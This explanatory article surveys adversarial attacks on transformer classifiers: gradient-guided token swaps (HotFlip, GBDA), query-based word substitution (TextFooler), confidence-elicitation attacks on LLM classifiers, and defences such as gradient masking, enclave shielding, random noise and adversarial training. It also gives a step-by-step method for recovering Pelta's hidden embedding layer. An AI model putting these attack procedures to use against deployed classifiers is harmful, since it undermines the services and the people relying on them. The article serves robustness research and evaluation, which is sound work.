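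These transfer attacks use the same perturbation budgets and require a public transformer fine-tuned on the same task, but no queries to the pair. It isn't clear why the surrogate trained on the pair's labels did so much worse on CIFAR-10, since it was also a ViT-B/32 with the same pretraining and training images. An attacker with one public model from each family could also blend the two models' gradients, as SAGA does, which would probably lower the pair's accuracy further.

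## What changes when the input is text?

An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255 but can't make such a small change to text, because each token must be an entry in the model's vocabulary. A language transformer first converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Backpropagation still gives a gradient for the embedding at each position, but a step along that gradient almost always ends at a point that matches no token's embedding, and the attacker can submit only real tokens.

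In a toy vocabulary with two numbers per word, "good" is (1, 0), "fine" is (0.8, −0.2), "nice" is (1.2, 0.1) and "decent" is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose a review contains "good", and the gradient of the loss there is (−2, 1). Adding a tenth of the gradient moves the embedding to (0.8, 0.1), which is not a word. Rounding to the nearest word gives "good" again, which undoes the attack. A longer step would reach a different word, but in hundreds of dimensions that word may have little to do with the sentence. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested attacks that step along the gradient and then round to the nearest word. Two attacks modelled on FGSM tended to produce incoherent text.

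Trying every possible text is infeasible. A 30-token passage with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens has about $10^{135}$ candidates, according to *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024).

### Scoring every swap at once

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient only to rank swaps between real tokens. If $g_i$ is the token gradient at position $i$, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by about

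$$\Delta L \approx g_i \cdot \big(e(b) - e(a)\big)$$

where $e$ gives a token's embedding. In the toy example, changing "good" to "decent" moves the embedding by (−0.5, 0.5), so the estimate is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. "Fine" scores 0.2 and "nice" scores −0.3, so HotFlip would choose "decent".

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and estimating the effect of each swap then takes only a dot product. A 43-token news item has about 1.3 million possible single swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own forward pass. HotFlip combines several swaps by recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the most promising partial sequences of swaps.

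Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads individual characters and has no transformer layers. Their attack, HotFlip, succeeded 98.2% of the time on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics. Changing only "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for one article from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Human readers had a median accuracy of 85.7% on the altered texts, close to their 87.5% on the originals.

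Swapping whole words was much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level sentiment classifier, they required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they did not replace common function words. They found adversarial examples for only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the score to choose word changes that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training another model. Gradient-guided token search has also produced adversarial inputs that transferred from one chat model to another.

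### A swap is a large step

HotFlip estimates the effect of a token swap as if the loss kept the same slope all the way from one embedding to the other. In a transformer, a swap also changes the token's key, which can shift attention weights across the whole sequence. The gradient reflects almost none of this shift if a head is saturated, as in the earlier two-token example.

Su and colleagues measured the error in gradient estimates on text retrievers, which find passages that match a search query. The token swap with the best estimate was actually the best 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. A random choice from 32,500 tokens would be among the ten best 0.03% of the time, so the gradient is very good for narrowing down the candidates but poor for choosing the best one.

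Attackers therefore compute the true loss for the swaps on the shortlist. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) does this for the top 50 candidates at each position, and reports that checking at least ten is critical. When HotFlip is used on retrievers, it checks swaps at one random position at a time. Su and colleagues instead divided 150 checks among all 30 positions of a passage. Against one retriever, this raised the share of searches that returned the attacker's passage from 65.7% to 80.9%.

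### Optimising a distribution over tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, made the choice of token itself continuous. Their attack, GBDA, keeps an adjustable number $\Theta_{ij}$ for each position $i$ and vocabulary entry $j$. Softmax turns each position's numbers into probabilities $\pi_{ij}$, and the model receives a weighted mix of embeddings:

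$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e(j)$$

If "good" has a probability of 0.6 and "decent" 0.4, the mix of their embeddings is (0.8, 0.2). The loss changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust them.

A mix is no more a word than the endpoint of a gradient step, and an attack that works only on mixes is useless. GBDA therefore adds random noise $g_{ij}$ and divides by a temperature $T$, a method called the Gumbel-softmax:

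$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

With this kind of noise, "good" gets the largest share in 60% of draws and "decent" in 40%. A low temperature then pushes each draw close to a single token. Even without noise, a temperature of 0.1 would turn shares of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.98 and 0.02. The attack therefore optimises over inputs that resemble real word choices.

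GBDA minimises three terms together:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(e(\tilde\pi))\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi)$$

The first term is the correct class's lead over the others, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second is the text's negative log-likelihood under a language model, which is higher for less probable text. The third measures the change in meaning by comparing a language model's token representations of the original and altered texts. After 100 optimisation steps, the attacker samples whole texts from the distribution and submits them until one succeeds.

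Guo and colleagues attacked BERT directly and also through GPT-2, an early text-generating transformer. Yelp and IMDB are sets of customer and film reviews.

| BERT's accuracy | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 95.1% | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| White-box attack, up to 100 samples | 2.5% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Transfer from GPT-2, up to 1,000 samples | 8.8% | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Text sampled from the same GPT-2 distributions reduced the accuracy of two other transformers, ALBERT and RoBERTa, to 7.5% and 10.7% on AG News. This test is easier for the attacker than the usual one for images, which allows a single try. On AG News, the transfer attack queried BERT an average of 107 times, though it needed only the labels. It also altered the text more than the white-box attack did, with a similarity to the original of 0.69 rather than 0.82.

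### Deleting words when there is no gradient

An attacker who sees only scores has an advantage with text that they lack with images, because a text has few positions to test. TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, deletes each word in turn and records how much the score $F_y$ of the correct class falls:

$$I_i = F_y(X) - F_y(X \text{ without } w_i)$$

This takes 43 queries for a 43-word text, while measuring every slope of a 224-by-224 colour image takes more than 150,000.

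A deletion works as a finite difference with one large, fixed step. If a blank token with embedding $e_\varnothing$ takes the word's place, the first-order estimate of the fall is

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} F_y \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses this relation in the other direction, estimating each token's contribution to a reward model's score from one backward pass instead of a separate forward pass for every token. Actually deleting a token avoids linearisation error, because the result includes any shift in attention. However, deletion shows only which words matter, while a gradient also indicates what to replace them with.

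TextFooler has to find replacements by trial. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 synonyms, drops those with a different part of speech, and submits the rest to the model. It discards any swap that changes the sentence's meaning too much according to an automatic similarity measure. If any remaining swaps change the label, it takes the one closest in meaning. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the score most and moves to the next word.

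On AG News, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, with an average of 357 queries and 22% of the words changed. When Jin and colleagues chose the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 80.8%, so most of the attack's effect comes from how it selects the words to change.

Its examples transferred poorly. BERT kept about 90% accuracy on IMDB reviews that fooled a convolutional classifier and about 88% on those that fooled a recurrent one, compared with 91% on clean reviews. Guo and colleagues did far better with GPT-2 as the surrogate. The two results don't conflict, because GPT-2 is itself a transformer and they allowed up to 1,000 tries.

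### Has the meaning survived?

A small enough pixel budget more or less guarantees that an image keeps its true label, but limiting the number of changed words doesn't do the same for text, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. One of GBDA's published successes comes from a task where the model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. The attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the model's answer went from contradiction to entailment. The correct answer arguably changed too, in which case the model made no mistake.

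*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible requirements for an adversarial text into four types: it should keep the original's meaning, stay grammatical, overlap closely with the original, and not arouse a reader's suspicion. Which ones apply depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while people who share pirated documents may not care if the text looks altered.

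In one study, people rated whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning, and the average score was 3.28 on a scale where 4 meant "agree". Tightening the attack's limits to match human judgement and adding a grammar checker cut its success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning.

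Jin and colleagues' own raters gave much more favorable ratings. They gave altered film reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time, and scored the similarity of meaning at 0.91 out of 1. The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar just because they differ by only a few words. Keeping the label is also a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, because a hostile review can be altered to make a different complaint and still be hostile. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) accordingly treats validity (whether people still give the original label) separately from naturalness (whether they suspect tampering).

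The harshest figures show that accuracy under attack makes classifiers look more fragile than they are when it is computed with automatic similarity checks alone. They don't show that nearly all these attacks fail, because validity is the right test for a claim that a classifier makes mistakes.

### How robust are current classifiers?

Without a defence, newer encoders do little better than BERT. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler on a standard set of film-review sentences. Accuracy under attack was 6.6% for BERT, 7.8% for RoBERTa and 8.6% for the newer DeBERTa. The best defence, which softens the model's confidence during training, raised these figures to between 43% and 56%. But both attacks in the benchmark use changes in the model's probabilities to guide their search, so some of the gain may come from making those changes less useful to the search.

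Adversarial training on shifted embeddings, the closest equivalent to the method used for images, raised BERT's accuracy only to 8.7%. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2017, when training on embedding noise lowered HotFlip's success rate from 98.2% to 87.4%, while training on real character swaps lowered it to 69.3%. Making a model resist small changes to each token's embedding seems to help little when attackers can only replace tokens with other tokens.

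The set of permitted swaps is finite but can be too large for a defender to check in full. If each of 20 words can stay unchanged or be replaced by one of five synonyms, there are $6^{20}$ possible texts, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Work on certified robustness, such as *S-GBT* (2026), therefore looks for mathematical bounds that cover every allowed substitution at once.

Results for the same attack vary widely between papers. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, report that BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacements, leaves a BERT classifier with 81.6% accuracy on AG News. Guo and colleagues report 13.0% for the same attack, model type and dataset. The most likely cause is different attack settings. Singh and colleagues' own method evolves a population of altered texts using only the model's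 scores. It cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5% on film reviews, but only from 95.1% to 73.2% on AG News. Some of its swaps were clearly wrong, such as replacing "the" with "per".

Large language models can also serve as classifiers, often through services that return only text, without scores. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, instead asked the model how confident it was, on a scale from "lowest" to "highest", and kept the word swaps that lowered its stated confidence. With at most five words changed, they fooled Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B between 18% and 46% of the time, more often than attacks that used labels alone. The 46% rate came from a set of yes-or-no questions that Llama answered correctly only 60% of the time before any attack, so many of its correct answers were probably close to guesses.

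## Does hiding or disturbing the gradient protect a transformer?

Hiding a transformer's gradient stops only attackers who have no other way to find a change that raises its loss. A small change to an image raises the loss in proportion to the length of the model's input gradient $g$ and to the cosine between $g$ and the change. A defence that hides or disturbs $g$ lowers the cosine, because the attacker no longer knows which direction to choose. But the model is as sensitive as before, and its adversarial examples still exist. Adversarial training is meant to reduce that sensitivity, which should help however the attacker chooses a direction.

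### Replacing a blocked layer

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the best-known case against gradient masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the defenders had chosen.

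The gradients failed for different reasons. Some defences included a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Some changed each image at random, so each gradient applied to only one random draw. Others ran a long chain of network evaluations before classifying, so the gradient vanished or exploded during backpropagation.

Rounding shows how an attacker can get past a blocked step. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before the classifier $f$ sees the image. The rounding function $h$ is flat except where it jumps, so the chain rule multiplies the gradient by zero. But rounding barely changes the image, so $h(x) \approx x$, and the derivative of $x$ with respect to itself is 1. The attacker rounds as usual on the forward pass and acts on the backward pass as if rounding had done nothing:

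$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=h(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It works for any layer that the attacker can imitate with a differentiable function, and the imitation needn't be exact. The attacker should still use the real layer on the forward pass. Using the imitation in both directions made the attack much weaker or useless, presumably because it then optimises against a different model.

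Rounding doesn't remove much of the perturbation either. With eight levels, the gap between neighbours is about 0.143. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 8/255 (0.031) pushes only 22% of them across a rounding threshold, but each of those changes by the full 0.143, so the average change is still 0.031.

Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had said it was computationally impossible to run a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices. Averaging cut the defended model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times it was tested on the image.

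Thermometer encoding was an instructive failure. It replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off switches, so with ten switches, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the switches with smooth ramps on the backward pass and lowered the accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

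In the original results, examples transferred from another model had already lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the attack that supposedly had access to the gradient. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign of gradient masking, along with a one-step attack that beats an iterated one and an attack that still fails on some images when the perturbation budget is unlimited.

### Hiding the first layer in hardware

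Athalye and colleagues assumed that the attacker could inspect the whole defence. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) introduced Pelta, which instead puts the first layer in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The device's owner can't read this part of the processor.

Pelta is meant for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. Every participant has a copy of the model, so a dishonest participant could compute the model's gradients, use them to make an adversarial example, and use that example against everyone else's copy.

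Phones and other small devices often have an enclave called TrustZone, which may offer only about 30 MB of memory. Large transformers can exceed 500 MB, so Pelta hides only the start of a ViT. The enclave cuts the image into patches, multiplies them by the embedding matrix $E$, and adds the class token and position embeddings. The remaining layers run in ordinary memory.

This is enough to stop the attacker from applying the chain rule all the way to the pixels, because a patch's pixel gradient is its token gradient multiplied by $E^T$. The attacker can still compute the token gradients, but can't turn them into pixel gradients without $E$. Hiding a layer in the middle of the model wouldn't work as well, because the device needs correct gradients on both sides of that layer for training.

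Queyrut and colleagues estimate that ViT-L/16 needs 15.16 MB of enclave memory. Adding a BiT model for the mixed pair takes at most another 0.32 MB, so the total stays below 16 MB. They calculated these figures by adding up the sizes of the hidden values. In the experiments, they simulated the enclave by withholding those values from the attack, and didn't measure how much the hardware would slow the model down.

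The simulated attacker replaced the missing step with an upsampling layer whose weights were random, then ran the usual attacks. These are the results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each model had classified correctly, with a budget of 0.031:

| Robust accuracy | PGD, no shield | PGD, Pelta | APGD, no shield | APGD, Pelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.9% |
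| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

Pelta also protected an ensemble that picks ViT-L/16 or BiT-M-R101x3 at random for each input against SAGA, the attack that blends two models' gradients. Robust accuracy rose from 27.2% to 98.8% when Pelta shielded both models. Shielding only the transformer gave 49.7%, because SAGA then targeted only the BiT model and fooled it almost every time.

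Random noise within the same budget left the pair with 98.9% accuracy, so SAGA had become about as harmless as noise. One would expect this from random upsampling weights, because the attacker knows how each token should change but not which pixels would change it that way. Convolutional networks were less well protected, which Queyrut and colleagues attribute to the layout of the networks' internal features. A gradient from just after the first convolution still shows roughly where in the image to make changes.

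These results show that a random matrix is a poor substitute for $E$, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who tries to find a better one.

### Can the attacker recover the hidden layer?

Queyrut and colleagues recognise that BPDA is the natural attack to try against Pelta, but they give two reasons why it might fail. The attacker has limited time before the server sends out a new model, and they assume the attacker knows nothing about the hidden parameters.

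The second assumption is doubtful for the models that Pelta is meant to protect. Federated projects often start from a public ViT and fine-tune it, and anyone can download the public version with its embedding matrix. Suppose fine-tuning adds an unrelated change to that matrix, and the change contributes $\rho$ times as much to the pixel gradient as the original does. The cosine between the attacker's gradient and the true one is then

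$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

A 10% change gives a cosine of 0.995. A change as large as the original gives 0.71, while query attacks often work with a cosine below 0.1. One can easily measure how far fine-tuning moves the embedding matrix, but Queyrut and colleagues left attacks with public embeddings, or with a trained approximation, to future work. No later paper seems to have tested either on Pelta. Queyrut and colleagues note that a defender could avoid the problem by training the first layer from scratch.

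That might not be enough, because the tokens have to leave the enclave before the other layers can use them. Pelta's formal description treats the tokens as hidden, but Queyrut and colleagues also describe passing the last shielded layer's output to the unprotected part of the model. An attacker who can read the tokens there could work out $E$ exactly from five images. The first is black. In each of the other four, the attacker raises one pixel value per patch, at a different position in each patch. Subtracting the black image's tokens removes the position lists and leaves one row of $E$ per patch. An image has 196 patches and $E$ has 768 rows, so four images cover them all.

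Hiding more layers would make this harder, but even one transformer layer of ViT-L/16 is too large for a 30 MB enclave. It has about 12.6 million weights, which take up 50 MB at the usual four bytes each.

Experiments on convolutional networks suggest that attackers can use public models to seriously weaken this kind of shield. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) studied attackers who copy the exposed layers, replace the hidden ones with layers from a public model, and train the result on images labelled by the target. They use less than 1% as many images as the target's training set contains. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy was 93.9% accurate when an enclave hid the first four layers, compared with 95.9% when nothing was hidden and 19.9% when everything was.

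Zhang and colleagues also made PGD examples on the stolen copies and tested them on the originals. In 17 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, a defender hiding layers from the input onward had to hide the whole network before these examples transferred no better than those of an attacker who sees only labels. The result doesn't carry over directly to ViTs, because patch embedding differs from a stack of convolutions, but a ViT's first layer is simpler than the layers that failed to protect these networks.

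In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) put a whole ViT in an enclave. This can make a model up to 50 times slower, so they replace each large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones and give more capacity to the layers that affect accuracy most. They report that this matches the speed of the device's graphics processor in some configurations when processing one image at a time. Their design prevents attacks through exposed tokens. But they train the compressed model to reproduce the original's outputs, so an attacker who has the original probably still has a good surrogate.

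An attacker can fool a hidden model without reconstructing it. Queyrut and colleagues state that Pelta offers no protection against black-box attacks, which never use the hidden values. Mahmood and colleagues found that, at the same budget on CIFAR-10, RayS using labels alone reduced an unshielded ViT-L/16 to 14.5% accuracy, and examples transferred from ViT-B/32 reduced it to 24.5%. Pelta doesn't change the model's answers, so these attacks should work just as well against a shielded model. The gap between 14.5% and 99.2% is the same warning sign that exposed thermometer encoding. In federated learning, the attacker runs the model on their own device, so no service can count the queries.

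### Adding noise to the answers

A hosted service already hides its gradients, and its problem is attackers who estimate them. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a simple response. Before classifying each query, the service adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\nu$ to every pixel value. An attacker who measures a slope with step $\mu$ then gets

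$$\frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}$$

Here $u$ is the attacker's random direction, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the service's noise on the two queries.

To first order, the attacker's step changes the loss by $\mu\,(g\cdot u)$ and the noise changes it by $\nu\,g\cdot(v_1-v_2)$. These changes are typically $\mu\lVert g\rVert$ and $\sqrt2\,\nu\lVert g\rVert$ in size. With $\nu = 0.02$, about five grey levels, and $\mu = 0.001$, the change from the noise is typically 28 times as large as the one the attacker wants to measure.

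The noise disrupts the attack much more than the classification, because the classification is right as long as the correct class has the highest score, while the attacker relies on a small difference between two scores. On ResNet-50, noise of 0.02 lowered clean accuracy only from 74.9% to 73.0%.

Write $s = \sqrt2\,\nu/\mu$ for the ratio of noise to signal. For an attack such as NES, which averages slopes along many random directions, the typical cosine with the true gradient falls from $\sqrt{q/d}$ to about

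$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{d\,(1+s^2)}}$$

where $q$ is the number of directions and $d$ the number of pixel values. The attacker therefore needs $1+s^2$ times as many queries for the same accuracy. That factor is 801 for a step of 0.001 but only 9 for a step of 0.01, and 1.3 for a step of 0.05.

A larger step is thus effective against noise, but curvature limits how large it can be. Qin and colleagues found that raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

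The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers. For NES, this is slightly worse than using the same number of queries to try new directions, because NES already averages its measurements. Repeating each direction $M$ times with the same total number of queries changes the factor $1+s^2$ to $M+s^2$. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found that repeating each query ten times raised NES's failure rate on ImageNet slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, with a limit of 10,000 queries, $\nu = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.001$. Ten times as many queries lowered it only to 69.1%.

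Square Attack benefits much more from repetition because it keeps or rejects each change based on the answer it gets, and a misleading answer can make it keep a bad change. Ten repeats cut its failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1% under the same query limit.

Qin and colleagues also let attackers tune both the step size and the number of repeats. These are the failure rates on ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries:

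| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES fails | Bandits fails | Square Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning on noisy images, then noise of 0.05 | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training, then noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

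Adding noise takes little compute and makes gradient estimates much less useful, but a defender has to judge it by the best attack available. With noise of 0.02, Square Attack still fooled the model on about 90% of images. Qin and colleagues also proved that an upper limit on the attacker's error rises with the ratio $\nu/\mu$, but an upper limit doesn't guarantee that the error will be large.

They tested only convolutional networks. A ViT might tolerate more noise without losing accuracy, since Shi and colleagues needed much more random noise to make one misclassify a photograph. That would let a service choose a larger $\nu$, but these results don't show how much protection it would add.

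### Limiting and comparing queries

A query limit makes noise more effective, because an attack that needs nine times as many queries is more likely to reach the limit before it succeeds. Without noise, even a strict limit mainly protects images that are hard to attack, since Square Attack often needs no more than a few dozen queries.

A service can also look for attacks in progress. The queries in an attack are usually small variations on one image, while ordinary users send more varied pictures. Qin and colleagues describe two defences that therefore compare each query with earlier ones, and a third, AdvMind, that tries to infer the attacker's aim. They object that an attacker can leave long intervals between queries, which forces the service to store and search a long history. They give no detection rates, so it is unclear how many attacks such a system would catch or how often it would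 wrongly flag an ordinary user.

Query limits and detection can do little against an example made entirely on a surrogate, because it reaches the service as a single query. Qin and colleagues exclude transfer attacks, arguing that attackers rarely have the target's training data. That argument is weak if the target is a fine-tuned public ViT, because Mahmood and colleagues' transfer results depended on the models sharing pretraining and a task, and an attacker can often guess both.

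### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training was the exception among the defences that Athalye and colleagues tested. It looks for weights that keep the loss low on the worst permitted version of each training image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training leaves the gradient available to attackers, but following it causes fewer errors. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model below 47%. With the same budget, they reduced the accuracy of four defences based on obfuscated gradients to between 0% and 5%, and that of a fifth to 9%.

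Much recent work on transformers applies this training to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP can classify pictures from a new dataset without further training by comparing them with the names of the classes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned the version with a ViT-B/32 image encoder on adversarial pictures from the web and their captions. At a budget of 1/255, the best resulting model had a clean accuracy of 55.8% and an average robust accuracy of 38.4% over several datasets and three attacks. It still correctly classified about two-thirds of the images it could otherwise classify when their pixels changed by up to one grey level. This is progress on a hard task, but the budget is an eighth of that in the Pelta experiments.

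*S2O* (2026) produced smaller gains by using information about how the weights vary together when training ViT-B and DeiT-S. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.2 points for ViT-B and 3.4 for DeiT-S.

The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. With a $K$-step attack, every training batch needs $K$ forward and backward passes to make the adversarial images and one more to update the weights. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* uses only two steps, so each batch takes about three times as much computation as in ordinary training. All its experiments ran on a single A100 graphics processor. Awad and colleagues trained their 36 convolutional networks and transformers with free adversarial training, which needs less computation. It repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the images and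 the weights.

Adversarial training still takes a lot of compute for larger models. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), adversarial training of CLIP on ImageNet took about 10 hours on one A100 for ViT-B/16, but six days on four A100s for ViT-L/14, nearly 60 times as much GPU time. The method also needed written descriptions of the training images, and generating them with the larger of two captioning models took another ten days on two A100s.

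Some groups briefly fine-tune a finished model on adversarial images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) does this with two passes through the training data at a budget of 4/255. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead uses adversarial images during CLIP's pretraining on DataComp-1B, a huge collection of internet pictures. It trains in three stages to save computation. The last stage uses the largest images and four-step attacks at 8/255.

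Gradient masking can also distort the evaluation of these models. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that attacks are significantly stronger when they use 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This is probably because 16-bit arithmetic rounds more small gradient entries to zero. A model tested only at 16-bit precision may therefore look more robust than it is.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues point out that training with an l-infinity budget gives only limited protection under other norms. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained CLIP encoders resist universal perturbations (single changes that fool a model on many images) within an l-infinity budget. But it describes the protection as partial, and notes that such training reduces clean accuracy and is hard to afford at web scale. Awad and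 colleagues showed that attackers can also use a robust model as a surrogate.

Noise and adversarial training can work together because noise makes the gradient harder to estimate and training makes each step less harmful. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the combination raised Square Attack's failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. An attacker who has the model's weights can average out the noise, which would leave little protection beyond what training provides.
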